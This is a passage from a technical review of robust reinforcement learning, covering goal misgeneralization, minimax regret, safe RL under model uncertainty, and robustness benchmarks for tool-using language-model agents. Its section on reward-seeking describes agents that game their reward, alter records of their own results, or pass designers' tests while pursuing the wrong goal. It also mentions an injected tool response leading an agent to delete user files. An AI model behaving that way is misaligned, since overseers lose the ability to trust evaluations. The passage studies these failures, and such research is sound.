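$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)\;=\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\tilde R(\pi,P)$$

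Each policy has the same robust value under both goals, so both goals have the same robust policies. The values stay equal under a wider range of dynamics as long as the pharmacy stays at the end of the corridor.

The failure is possible even without strict equality, as long as every policy that is best for the proxy goal under a kernel in the set is also best for the intended goal under that kernel. Any policy that is best for the proxy goal under every kernel then also has the highest intended return under every kernel, so it is a robust policy.

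More robust capabilities may even make outcomes worse if a system applies them to the wrong goal, as Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue in work cited by *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). Suppose the hospital robot skids to a halt on 40 percent of its trips over wet floors, and a porter then collects the medicines. A better model of wet floors cuts these failures to 5 percent of trips. Once the pharmacy has moved, this improvement means that the robot leaves medicines unattended at the end of the corridor on 95 percent of wet-floor trips instead of 60 percent.

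Langosco and colleagues expect goal misgeneralization only if training is varied enough to produce skills that still work in new environments, since agents trained with too little variety tend to memorize sequences of actions. Varying the dynamics provides this variety without separating the goals, so it may make goal misgeneralization possible.

### Adding levels where the goals diverge

The proof applies only to sets of environments on which the goals agree, so other sets may still help. If designers also vary where the pharmacy is, a robot that always drives to the end of the corridor earns no reward in some of its training environments.

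In their analysis, Abdel Sadek and colleagues call each environment a level, which fixes the layout, starting position and dynamics. The agent can see which level it is in, and the level stays the same throughout a run. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a return on the intended goal that is more than a constant C below the best possible. It is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.

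The first theorem is about maximizing average return, as domain randomization does. Returns lie between 0 and 1. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are distinguishing. Since training rarely finds the exact optimum, the theorem covers every policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is at most ε, one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and its return on the intended goal there is more than βC below the best possible.

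The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy goal in every level. It loses no return in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, suppose a robot always goes to the end of the corridor, and the pharmacy is somewhere else in 1 percent of the training levels. The robot loses at most 0.01 of return on average in training, but in a hospital where the pharmacy is always somewhere else, it never makes a correct delivery.

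The theorem shows that a nearly optimal policy may have the wrong goal, but not how often training will find such a policy. That frequency depends on the network and the learning algorithm.

Their second theorem replaces average return with regret, which for a policy π in level θ is

$$G(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',\theta)-R(\pi,\theta)$$

A minimax-regret planner minimizes its largest regret over all levels. By the theorem, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its intended return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever mixture of the levels occurs there.

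Because the agent sees the level, a single policy can act optimally in each one. That policy has zero regret everywhere, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore on average over any mixture of levels. This bound doesn't depend on the share α, so it holds however rare the distinguishing levels are, provided that the search for the worst level finds them. If the search finds only a level whose regret is within η of the worst, the bound weakens to ε + η.

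Conversely, a policy that is within ε of the best for every possible mixture of levels must be within ε of minimizing worst-case regret. Designers who want protection against every shift among the levels therefore have to solve the minimax regret problem.

### Why the worst return is a poor guide here

Robust planning also ignores how rare a level is, so it may seem to offer the same protection. But a single level in which no policy can succeed is enough to prevent this. Suppose the hospital robot may face three levels, and in one of them the pharmacy is behind a locked door:

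| Pharmacy's location | Best possible return | Robot that goes to the pharmacy | Robot that goes to the end of the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the corridor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Side wing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Behind a locked door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest return | | 0 | 0 |
| Highest regret | | 0 | 1 |

In the level with the locked door, every policy gets a return of 0. This is the worst case for both robots, so a planner that maximizes worst-case return does not favor the first one, whatever happens in the side wing. Regret in the locked level is 0 for both robots because neither could have done better there. The second robot's largest regret is therefore in the side wing, where it needs more training.

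The same failure can occur when the level is solvable but its maximum return is low. If the best possible return behind the door is 0.05, the right and wrong policies have worst-case returns of 0.05 and 0, so training that is accurate only to within 0.1 may still produce the wrong one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show in general that maximizing the worst return permits goal misgeneralization when some levels have a low maximum return.

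If the worst-case values tie exactly, the best-effort rule of Abate and colleagues would correctly choose the first robot, which does at least as well in every level and better in one. But the rule compares only policies that share the highest worst-case value, so a slight difference in the locked level could override a large one in the side wing. Engineers could also remove unsolvable levels, but they would first have to identify them, and they couldn't tell from low return alone whether a level is unsolvable or the policy is poor.

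Minimizing regret has its own price when the agent cannot see which level it is in. In the loading yard, a robot without a rain sensor has to use the same policy on wet and dry days:

| Policy | Return on dry days | Return on wet days | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the narrow route | 10 | −12 | 15.95 |
| Always the long route | 5 | 3.95 | 5 |
| The narrow route at random 24 percent of the time | 6.19 | 0.14 | 3.81 |

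The third policy minimizes the worst regret, but its lowest return is 0.14, compared with 3.95 for a robot that always takes the long route. A missed opportunity on a dry day adds to regret in the same way as a loss on a wet one. Someone who needs a minimum return should therefore keep the worst-case return as a separate requirement. When the agent sees the level, minimizing regret doesn't conflict with maximizing the worst-case return, because a policy with zero regret is best in every level and so has the highest worst-case return.

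Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their second theorem to agents that see only part of the level. The bound on the shortfall grows by the difference between the smallest possible worst-case regret and the regret no policy can avoid in deployment. If every day in the yard turns out dry, this difference is 3.81 − 0 = 3.81, which is how much the third policy loses compared with a robot that always takes the narrow route.

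### Three grid worlds

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three simple worlds where a mouse moves through a grid maze. In most training levels, pursuing the intended goal or the proxy goal earns the same reward. The researchers varied the share of training levels where the rewards differ, trying values from one in 100,000 to one in ten, as well as none and all. They then tested every agent on 256 levels where the rewards differ.

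| Grid world | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Levels that separate them | Share needed by domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10 percent |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish in different places | About 1 percent |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10 percent |

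Below these shares, agents trained with domain randomization did well in ordinary levels but followed the proxy goal in levels that separated the two goals. This fits the first theorem. An agent that ignores 5 percent of its levels loses at most 5 percent of the highest possible return, and ordinary training may not remove a loss that small. Training for much longer made the agents in Cheese on a Dish only slightly more robust.

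A share of 2 percent was enough in CoinRun, but agents trained with it would have failed in two of these three worlds, so no single share is safe for every task.

The researchers compared domain randomization with two methods that search for levels with high regret. Prioritized level replay keeps a collection of the levels where the agent's estimated regret is highest. It alternates between sampling new levels to see if they belong in the collection and training the agent on the stored ones. ACCEL does the same but also makes random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the changed levels that have high regret.

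Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also used an ideal estimate from a separate algorithm that solved each maze exactly.

The regret-based methods usually prevented misgeneralization at shares of separating levels where domain randomization failed. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded when 1 percent of training levels were separating levels, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with the ideal estimate was robust in all three worlds, even with one separating level in 100,000. In most cases, the methods selected separating levels far more often than those levels occurred in the training distribution, as expected from the theory.

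The practical regret estimate failed badly in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. This is probably because chests are rare in the separating levels, so an agent that concentrates on keys seldom achieves a high return by luck. Suppose the best possible return in a level is 1, but the agent has never earned more than 0.2, which is also its current average. The estimated regret is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, although the true regret is 0.8. ACCEL then discards a level that would correct the agent. Editing levels may make this worse by filling the collection with variations on levels whose regret ACCEL has overestimated relative to the rest.

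The ideal estimate isn't available for most real tasks, because engineers who could calculate the best return for, say, a hospital robot in every building would already have a good planner. The experiments with the ideal estimate therefore show what better estimates could achieve, and those with the practical estimate show what current methods achieve.

Both methods also depended on first finding at least one separating level. In the main experiments, the edits could change a level's details but never turn an ordinary level into a separating one. When the researchers allowed edits that could do this, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even though the training distribution contained no separating levels. Someone still had to decide that the cheese's position could change. A designer who lets the software move walls and trolleys but not the pharmacy would get no benefit.

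### Where the reward must be right

Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't assume that designers know the proxy goal in advance, a considerable advantage over building tests by hand. But they assume that once the search has found levels that distinguish the two goals, training can include them. That is reasonable for a simulator with movable objects, but not for a robot that learns only in one building. If every available level rewards both goals alike, designers need another approach, such as an agent that recognizes unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to do.

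They also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. Designers usually check a reward in ordinary situations, but the search favors unusual ones. Suppose the hospital's simulator rewards the robot for crossing a line drawn at the old pharmacy door. In a level where the pharmacy has moved, a robot that goes to the new pharmacy has high measured regret, so training teaches it to go to the old door. Minimizing regret then reinforces the wrong goal more than ordinary training would.

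As a response, the researchers suggest that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels of this kind. Robust planning has a natural way to do so, which is to add an uncertainty set ℛ of reward functions:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R_r(\pi,P)$$

where R_r is the expected return under reward function r. For example, the designers might be unsure whether the robot should deliver to the pharmacy or to the end of the corridor. When the two are in different places and the robot has time for only one trip, each destination is worth 1 under one reward function and 0 under the other. A robot that chooses at random has a worst-case return of 0.5. If it can stop and ask a nurse, and the delay reduces the return to 0.8 under either reward function, the robust policy is to ask.

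The value of 0.5 depends on a link between the two rewards, as in Grand-Clément's example of the two doors. If the designers give each destination a separate range of rewards from 0 to 1, the adversary sets both to 0, and the robot has no reason to make either trip.

A set of reward functions covers only the goals that somebody listed. If neither candidate depends on how fast the robot passes patients, the worst case doesn't either. The set also fails to separate the candidates in levels where they agree. When the pharmacy is at the end of the corridor, each policy earns the same return under both reward functions, so the set adds no information for a network trained only in such levels. The network may still learn to go to the end of the corridor without asking. Uncertainty about the reward can improve the training objective, but designers still need levels in which the candidate goals lead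 to different behaviour.

### What decides between goals that tie

When two goals earn the same return throughout training, something other than return determines which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour a proxy goal that is simpler to recognize or that rewards them more often along the way. According to work from 2026, the outcome can also depend on the agent's initial tendencies and the order of its training.

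In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse an agent that starts as a mixture of fixed policies and learns only how often to use each one. They prove that training eliminates the policies that earn less than the highest reward. Among those that tie for the highest reward, training steadily increases the ratio between the more common and the less common ones.

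In the hospital, suppose that half of the robot's initial behaviour is useless and earns 0. Another 30 percent follows the rule "go to the end of the corridor", and 20 percent follows "go to the pharmacy". Both rules earn 1. Under their equations, when the useless behaviour has dropped to 1 percent, the corridor rule accounts for 82 percent and the pharmacy rule for 17 percent. The corridor rule's small initial advantage grows, even though the rewards are equal, because each rule gains in proportion to how often the robot uses it.

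They demonstrated the selection with a small language model. They taught it with 1,500 example answers to imitate two characters who received the same multiple-choice questions under two labels, A and B. One character answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and the other did the reverse. The model imitated each about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers under label A only. Accuracy under A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy under B fell from 0.40 to 0.

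The model could still produce the right answers, because the questions were the same under both labels. Training had selected the character that did best under label A, along with that character's behaviour under label B. The experiment shows that successful training in one set of environments can worsen behaviour outside it, even when the required skill is the same. It doesn't measure how common such failures are in ordinary models, because the researchers built this model to fail in this way.

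Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents without such built-in characters. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve learned to pursue a single object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned to pursue one object and then a second. The researchers tested each agent on all 276 pairs formed from 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 runs.

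Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicted which object the agent would choose. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. An engineer could therefore test a policy on some conflicts between goals and predict its choices in others with reasonable accuracy.

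Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did. The maze agents of Langosco and colleagues followed colour instead, choosing the yellow gem over the red line, so a rule of thumb from one set of agents may not hold for another.

After the second stage of training, agents also still valued features of the object from the first stage, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second object's new features. Reversing the order of the stages could change the agents' final preferences considerably.

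Engineers who discover that the hospital robot goes to the end of the corridor may retrain it briefly with the pharmacy in the side wing. But both tasks involve the same corridor and trolleys, so the robot may keep its old habit wherever the new training doesn't correct it. It seems safer to include, from the beginning of training, levels where the two goals require different actions, though Brown and Young did not test this. After any retraining, engineers should repeat all the earlier tests of the goal, not only those that prompted the retraining.

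### Varied training and reward-seeking

Even if training includes enough levels to rule out narrow proxy goals such as corridors and corners, an agent could still earn a perfect score by learning to do whatever the training process rewards, which is called reward-seeking. In a level with a correct reward, a sufficiently skilled reward-seeking agent behaves exactly as its designers intend, so its regret is 0 however the layout changes. Searching for high-regret levels therefore cannot expose it.

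A policy that pursues the reward instead of the intended goal misbehaves only when the action that earns the most reward is not the intended one, for example when the agent can alter the record of its own results. Training on such cases with the same faulty reward makes the problem worse, because the unwanted behaviour earns more reward. Engineers have to judge the agent's behaviour in these cases by some means other than the reward.

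Reward-seeking is less of a concern for a small network that steers a mouse through a maze, since the network is unlikely to represent how its designers calculate reward. Language models, however, can reason about that calculation in words. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes that training favours a motivation to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training reinforces, and that motivations that were more likely before training have an advantage.

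Variety in training can change the balance between these influences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

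If a model trains on 10,000 tasks in one environment, a habit that suits only that environment can be reinforced on all 10,000. If the tasks are spread evenly over 100 environments, each specialized habit can be reinforced on only 100 tasks, while a strategy that works in every environment can still be reinforced on all 10,000. This comparison assumes that what the model learns about the general strategy in one environment carries over to the others.

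*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a toy model. Enough variety allows reward-seeking to dominate by the end of training, however unlikely it is at the start. The boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of initial probability and variety, so each tenfold drop in initial probability requires multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

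The advice to vary the training environments still stands, though the prediction complicates it. Without variety, the hospital robot learns to go to the end of the corridor and fails when the pharmacy moves. A reward-seeking agent would deliver to the right place wherever the reward is correct, and could fail only where the reward is wrong, missing or open to manipulation. Those failures may be rarer, but they are harder to find, because an agent that understands how its designers score it can also do well on their tests.

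Evidence from trained models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and used invented documents to teach each one that its grader and another authority, such as its users, preferred different things. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Both studies varied the amount of reinforcement learning, not the degree of variety, so neither directly tests the prediction about variety.

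## Testing robust policies in simulation, on robots and in language-model agents

Engineers also have to test the finished policy, even if they are satisfied with the uncertainty set, the state description and the learned goal. For most robots, that policy is a neural network that only approximates the robust policy. Training may stop at a policy whose worst-case performance is far below the best possible, and the network's estimate of that performance may be wrong.

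### Designing the test

A sound test starts by freezing the policy so that it stops learning and behaviour can be compared across conditions. Engineers then change one factor at a time, such as friction or delay, in several steps. This shows which factors matter and how quickly performance falls. They also need to change factors together, because a real machine differs from its simulator in many ways at once, and a robot that can handle a heavier load or a slower motor separately may not handle both together.

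Some test conditions should fall outside the range the policy saw in training, and some should involve a different kind of change. For example, Korkmaz's Atari policies were trained against small adversarial pixel changes but failed when the screen became brighter. Engineers should also report harm separately from return, because a high return can hide it.

A few tests don't work on a frozen policy. Noise in the reward, for example, affects only learning, so Chen and colleagues add it during training and then test the resulting policy under normal conditions.

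### Twenty algorithms under 220 conditions

The main comparison for their library, released in October 2026, covers 14 robust algorithms and six standard ones. The six related libraries and benchmarks they list evaluate at most four robust algorithms each. The simulated tasks include hopping, walking, opening a door, crossing a maze and driving a racing car. Some of the algorithms learn online, by interacting with a simulator, and others offline, from a fixed set of recorded transitions.

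The researchers trained each algorithm five times and ran each policy for 20 episodes under every condition that applied to it. The 220 conditions fall into four levels of severity. For the hopping robot, the conditions change gravity, the robot's build or its motor strength by 10 percent at the mildest level and 40 percent at the most severe. On the scoring scale, 0 is usually the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert or another reference policy.

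On average, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points more than the standard ones at the mildest level of change and 5.1 points more at the strongest. Both groups did worse as the changes grew, and robust training helped at every level but least at the strongest.

The size of the lead depends on which algorithms are compared. Many robust algorithms extend a standard one, and some of those standard algorithms were already better than average. The table therefore also gives each type's gain over the algorithms it builds on, where possible.

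| What the robust method changes | Gain over the average standard algorithm | Gain over its own base algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online: the learning objective or updates | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Online: the training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Offline: the learning objective or updates | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Offline: the training data | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline: adds a generative model of the dynamics | 9.8 | 2.5 |

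For the last two types, the 95 percent intervals for the gain over the base algorithm include zero. Longer training may account for part of the online gain. Two of the three methods behind the figure of 5.5 trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for their base algorithm. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original experiments on those methods had it too.

A second set of tests, on the hopping robot alone, compared kinds of shift. Among the online methods, domain randomization did best when the dynamics changed, as expected, but also when actions were delayed. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that alters the agent's observations, did best when either observations or actions were altered. The best offline method varied with the kind of shift. An engineer worried about delays therefore can't choose a method by the shift it was designed for.

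The researchers then tested the strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline one, RORL, under combined shifts. For the hopping robot, they changed friction, mass and motor strength, and added occasional pushes, noisy motor commands and a delay of 8 to 16 milliseconds. For a simulated arm that pushes an object, they made changes modelled on Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing experiment and moved the target by 25 centimetres.

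Changes in the dynamics lowered scores the most in both tasks. Delay alone reduced the hopping robot's score by about two thirds, because a robot that balances on one leg falls if its actions come late. Moving the target reduced the arm's score by about a quarter. With all the changes combined, both algorithms scored less than half of what they scored under normal conditions. The arm's test was extreme, with link masses from 0.03 to 32 times their normal values, but the hopping robot's masses varied by less than 20 percent.

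### Which methods use an uncertainty set

It would be easy to read these results as a verdict on robust planning, but most of the algorithms do something else:

| How the method seeks robustness | Examples | Set of transition kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case Bellman update within a radius of the data | RFQI | Explicit |
| Adversary worsens a learned model that must still fit the data | RAMBO, ROMB | Implied by the required fit |
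| Adversary pushes the robot with limited force | RARL | Implied by the limit on force |
| Adversary alters the agent's observations | ATLA, ATLA-SA | None |
| Smoothing, so that similar states lead to similar actions and values | RORL | None |
| Random physical parameters in training, average return | Domain randomization | A range of models, but no worst case |

Only RFQI applies the robust Bellman update to an explicit uncertainty set, with a total variation radius of 0.3 or 0.5. It has no matching standard algorithm, so Chen and colleagues left it out of the comparison with base algorithms, and they also left it out of the combined tests. The 10.3-point lead is therefore mainly evidence for randomization, adversaries, smoothing and learned models.

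The scoring also favors domain randomization, because each score is an average over test conditions and domain randomization maximizes a similar average. A method that improves performance in the worst condition but reduces it in the others could get a lower score even if it worked as intended. A test of worst-case planning should report the lowest score over the conditions as well as the average.

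### Model uncertainty in a cost limit

If designers set a limit d on expected accumulated harm, or cost, a robust policy has to respect it for every kernel in the uncertainty set:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P} C(\pi,P)\;\le\;d$$

where C(π,P) is the expected cost of policy π under kernel P. This is harder than ordinary robust planning because the kernel that is worst for cost may not be the one that is worst for return.

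Domain randomization uses the average cost across simulators instead of the maximum. Suppose a policy has an expected cost of 4 in nine simulators and 40 in a tenth, and the limit is 10. The average is 7.6, so the policy passes. If the real machine behaves like the tenth simulator, the policy's expected cost is four times the limit.

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method between the average and the maximum, which they call RAMU. It begins with a probability distribution over possible models. For each recorded transition, the algorithm samples several models, five in their experiments, and estimates the future cost from the next state that each one gives. It then sorts these estimates from highest to lowest and gives the highest the most weight:

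$$c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i\,Q_c(s'_i,a'_i)$$

Here c(s,a) is the immediate cost, and Q_c is the estimated future cost of taking action a′ᵢ in the sampled next state s′ᵢ. In the main experiments, the weights are about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06, from the highest cost estimate to the lowest. If the five estimates are 10, 4, 2, 1 and 1, their plain average is 3.6 and their weighted average is 6.0. The algorithm weights returns in the same way, except that the lowest estimate gets the most weight.

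Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to planning against an adversary that changes the probabilities of the models, within limits that depend on the weights. The adversary chooses separately for each state and action, and separately for return and cost. The algorithm finds the adversary's choice by sorting the samples, without a search.

RAMU also needs only one training environment. It creates its alternative models by multiplying each recorded change in the state by a random factor, between 0.8 and 1.2 in the experiments. If a robot moved 50 centimetres forward, it moves between 40 and 60 centimetres in the sampled models. If it didn't move sideways in the recorded transition, it doesn't move sideways in any sampled model, so the models leave out dangers such as a gust of wind from the side.

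*SPiDR* keeps domain randomization and changes the cost. Its starting point is an upper bound on the real cost of a policy, which equals the average cost in simulation plus a term that grows with the distance between the simulators and reality in the states the policy visits. Nobody can measure that distance in advance, so the algorithm uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a)$$

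At each step, the algorithm passes the current state and action to several simulators with different physical parameters, and each predicts the next state. The penalty v(s,a) is the variance of these predictions, summed over the components of the state, and λ sets its weight. Because the penalized cost has to stay within the limit, the policy learns to avoid situations where the predictions differ widely. In a test with a pole hinged to a cart, they differed most when the pole was nearly upright and the cart was pushing hard, which is where a small modelling error matters most.

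The penalty adds little computation, and using up to 32 simulators per step slowed training only slightly. With eight or more, policies stayed within their limits in all three tasks where the team varied the number. The proof that such a policy is safe requires the penalty to be at least as large as the term it replaces. When the simulators share an error, their predictions match and the penalty can be too small.

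### Two real robots and a simulated drawer

*SPiDR* trained policies entirely in simulation and tested them on two machines. One was a remote-controlled car that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so faster collisions had higher costs. Leaving the permitted area also had a cost. Each policy had five trials on the real car.

SPiDR stayed within the cost limit. Ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on the real car. In this task, SPiDR's caution also earned it more reward on the real car, because its policies drove more slowly, while those trained with ordinary domain randomization often overshot the target.

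The other machine was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn. A step counted as unsafe if any joint was in the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can strike each other. Each policy had ten trials. SPiDR again stayed within the limit on unsafe steps and domain randomization did not, although both lost a similar amount of reward moving from simulation to the robot. Repeating the experiment with a different learning algorithm gave the same result for the limit.

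SPiDR completed every trial on the Go1 without a fall, while RAMU followed the commands in 12 percent of its trials (± 4.8 points) and fell in the rest. RAMU was at a disadvantage because it had trained in a single simulator without randomization. The SPiDR team notes that one could combine the two and expects RAMU would then transfer better.

Ten trials are also too few to establish that falls are rare. If a policy completes ten independent trials without a fall, its true probability of falling could still be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence.

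The weight λ had to be tuned partly on the real robots. The team estimated a suitable range in simulation, then started with the largest value on the robot and lowered it until the measured cost was close to the limit. If the first value is large enough, the robot is safe from its first run, and later runs are needed only to improve performance. An engineer still has to judge from experience how large that first value should be.

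A simpler remedy is to train with a stricter limit and hope that the margin covers the gap. The team tried limits of 7.5 and 0 on the real car. The stricter limits reduced the cost, but not by enough, and with a limit of 0 the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met it even in simulation. A stricter limit also requires the same caution everywhere, including in states that the simulator models well.

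Chen and colleagues compared the same approaches on a simulated arm that opens a drawer. They tested each policy under 14 conditions beyond its training range, such as a heavier cabinet, more slippery handles and longer delays. Domain randomization and SPiDR both opened the drawer in 99.6 percent of episodes. But SPiDR kept the accumulated strain on the arm's joints within its limit in 84 percent of episodes, while domain randomization never did.

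Of the five methods in this comparison, only SPiDR and RAMU have a cost limit in their published training settings, so the other three were probably not trained to avoid strain. The result therefore does not show that domain randomization cannot protect the joints. The *SPiDR* experiments test this better, because there domain randomization was trained with the same limit and still exceeded it on the real machines.

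### Worst-case training or domain randomization

Queeney and Benosman compared the two approaches more directly, on five simulated tasks with a cost limit. All the methods used the same algorithm to update the policy. One version of domain randomization varied the physical parameter that would later change in the test, and another varied a different one. The researchers also trained policies against an adversary that took over 5 percent of the actions and tried to make the cost as high as possible. Return and cost are relative to ordinary training with a cost limit:

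| Training method | Policies within the cost limit | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a cost limit | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization, same parameter as the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU with more weight on bad outcomes | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

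Domain randomization had the highest return when the engineers correctly guessed which parameter would change, but it was hardly better than ordinary training when they guessed wrong. RAMU and the adversary used no knowledge of the coming change and kept more policies within the cost limit than either version of domain randomization. Randomization is therefore the better choice when it is known what will vary and average return matters most, while pessimistic training is better when the cost limit matters more or the change is hard to foresee.

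Most of RAMU's benefit came from considering more than one model, and a smaller part came from pessimism. With equal weights, RAMU raised the share of policies within the limit from 51 to 74 percent. Putting extra weight on bad outcomes added another 6 points.

Training with an adversary gave slightly better results still, but it deliberately causes unsafe actions. This is acceptable in a simulator but dangerous on a real machine. RAMU can learn from ordinary data, so engineers could use it where they have no good simulator.

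Engineers who don't know what will change may want to randomize over wider ranges. Hamed, Naik and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (July 2026). They trained three widely used algorithms on 18 simulated tasks, without randomization and with four increasingly wide ranges. The narrowest range varied the masses of the robot's parts between 0.85 and 1.15 times their normal values, and the widest between 0.5 and 1.8. They varied friction, damping, motor strength and part lengths in the same way.

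They then tested the policies in 15 environments close to normal and 15 further away, with masses 15 to 30 percent above or below normal. The two widest training ranges included all the more distant environments and the narrowest included none, but policies trained with the wide ranges did not consistently do better there. In a task where a robotic finger spins an object, policies trained with the narrowest range did well in environments outside that range.

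Randomization helped all three algorithms on some tasks, but widening the range further often reduced the gain. Hamed and colleagues explain that a wider range gives the agent a harder problem and less practice under each set of conditions. The agent can therefore get worse at the task because it has learned less, whereas a larger uncertainty set lowers the robust value even if the planner finds the exact solution.

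The study's transfer results come from the best of several training runs, so they don't show how reliably each randomization range produces a good policy. The study also includes no worst-case method, and all its tests are simulated. It is good evidence against the rule that more randomization is always safer, but it doesn't establish which range engineers should use.

Wider ranges also failed to make policies safe in a simulated version of the car task. *SPiDR* trained policies with a simple model of the car that ignored the forces between tyres and ground, then tested them in a model that included these forces. It widened the range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 for a parameter that controls how fast the car can drive, but policies trained with domain randomization exceeded the cost limit at every width.

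SPiDR met the limit in this task with the original range, although none of its training simulators included tyre forces either. This was probably because the simulators' predictions differed most for fast driving. The penalty made the policy slow down, and tyre forces matter less at low speed. The simulators didn't need to include the right physics, as long as their predictions differed in roughly the situations where the missing physics mattered.

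### Language-model agents that use tools

The size of a change is harder to measure when an agent acts on images or text. Chen and colleagues tested a model that uses camera images to move two robot arms and put a battery into a computer mouse. It kept 95 percent of its normal performance under the strongest change in gravity, but only 33 percent with the most blurred images. The blur altered the images by 13 percent on the researchers' measure, while a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and did almost no harm. An uncertainty set with a radius based on that measure would have treated the brightness change as more dangerous than the blur.

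Language-model agents that use tools raise the same difficulty. Such an agent reads a request, chooses a program such as a calendar or a search service, and calls it with suitable arguments. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, describe this as a decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state:

| Part of the process | In a tool-using agent | What they change in the tests |
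|---|---|---|
| State | What the user wants, how each tool works, and whether its service is running | – |
| Observation | The conversation, the list of tools and earlier results | Typing errors, reworded requests and descriptions |
| Action | A tool's name and its arguments | An extra tool with the same name or a similar function |
| Reward | Whether the call is correct, and perhaps its cost and speed | Misleading names or descriptions of a tool's cost or speed |
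| Transition | What happens when the tool runs | Timeouts, server errors, unreadable results |

The changes in the reward row alter the text the agent reads about each tool but not the scoring rule. In the terms used for robots, they are changes to the observations.

With this mapping, one could in principle define an uncertainty set of transition kernels, but defining a useful one is hard. The state includes the user's intentions and the inner workings of other companies' software, and the next observation can be any text. A total variation radius of 0.05 would let the adversary replace one tool response in 20 with whatever text does the most damage, such as a message that leads the agent to delete the user's files. The robust policy might then be to call no tools, like the delivery robot that stays parked. A Kullback-Leibler set, by contrast, is too narrow, because it excludes any error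 message that the nominal model never produces.

Zhou and colleagues instead compiled a list of 22 kinds of change. They linked each kind to a published study or to a fault reported in real agent software. In one report, a misspelt word in a request became the name of a tool that didn't exist. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name, and the agent software froze. The benchmark applies these changes to 199 ordinary tasks, producing 3,522 altered ones.

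In tests of 21 language models, typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percent, misleading information about tools lowered it by roughly 40 percent, and errors while a tool was running lowered it by roughly 30 percent. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

The researchers then applied domain randomization to a model with 3 billion parameters. They took an existing reinforcement learning recipe and replaced its roughly 4,000 ordinary training tasks with altered ones, which covered the 16 kinds of change in the observation, action and reward rows of the table. They left out all six kinds of runtime error to see whether robustness would carry over to them.

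Compared with a model trained by the same recipe on ordinary tasks, the new model closed about 27 percent of the accuracy gap on runtime errors and about 27 percent of the gap on misleading information, which had been part of its training. Both models had nearly the same accuracy on unaltered tasks (0.643 and 0.638), so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a general gain in skill.

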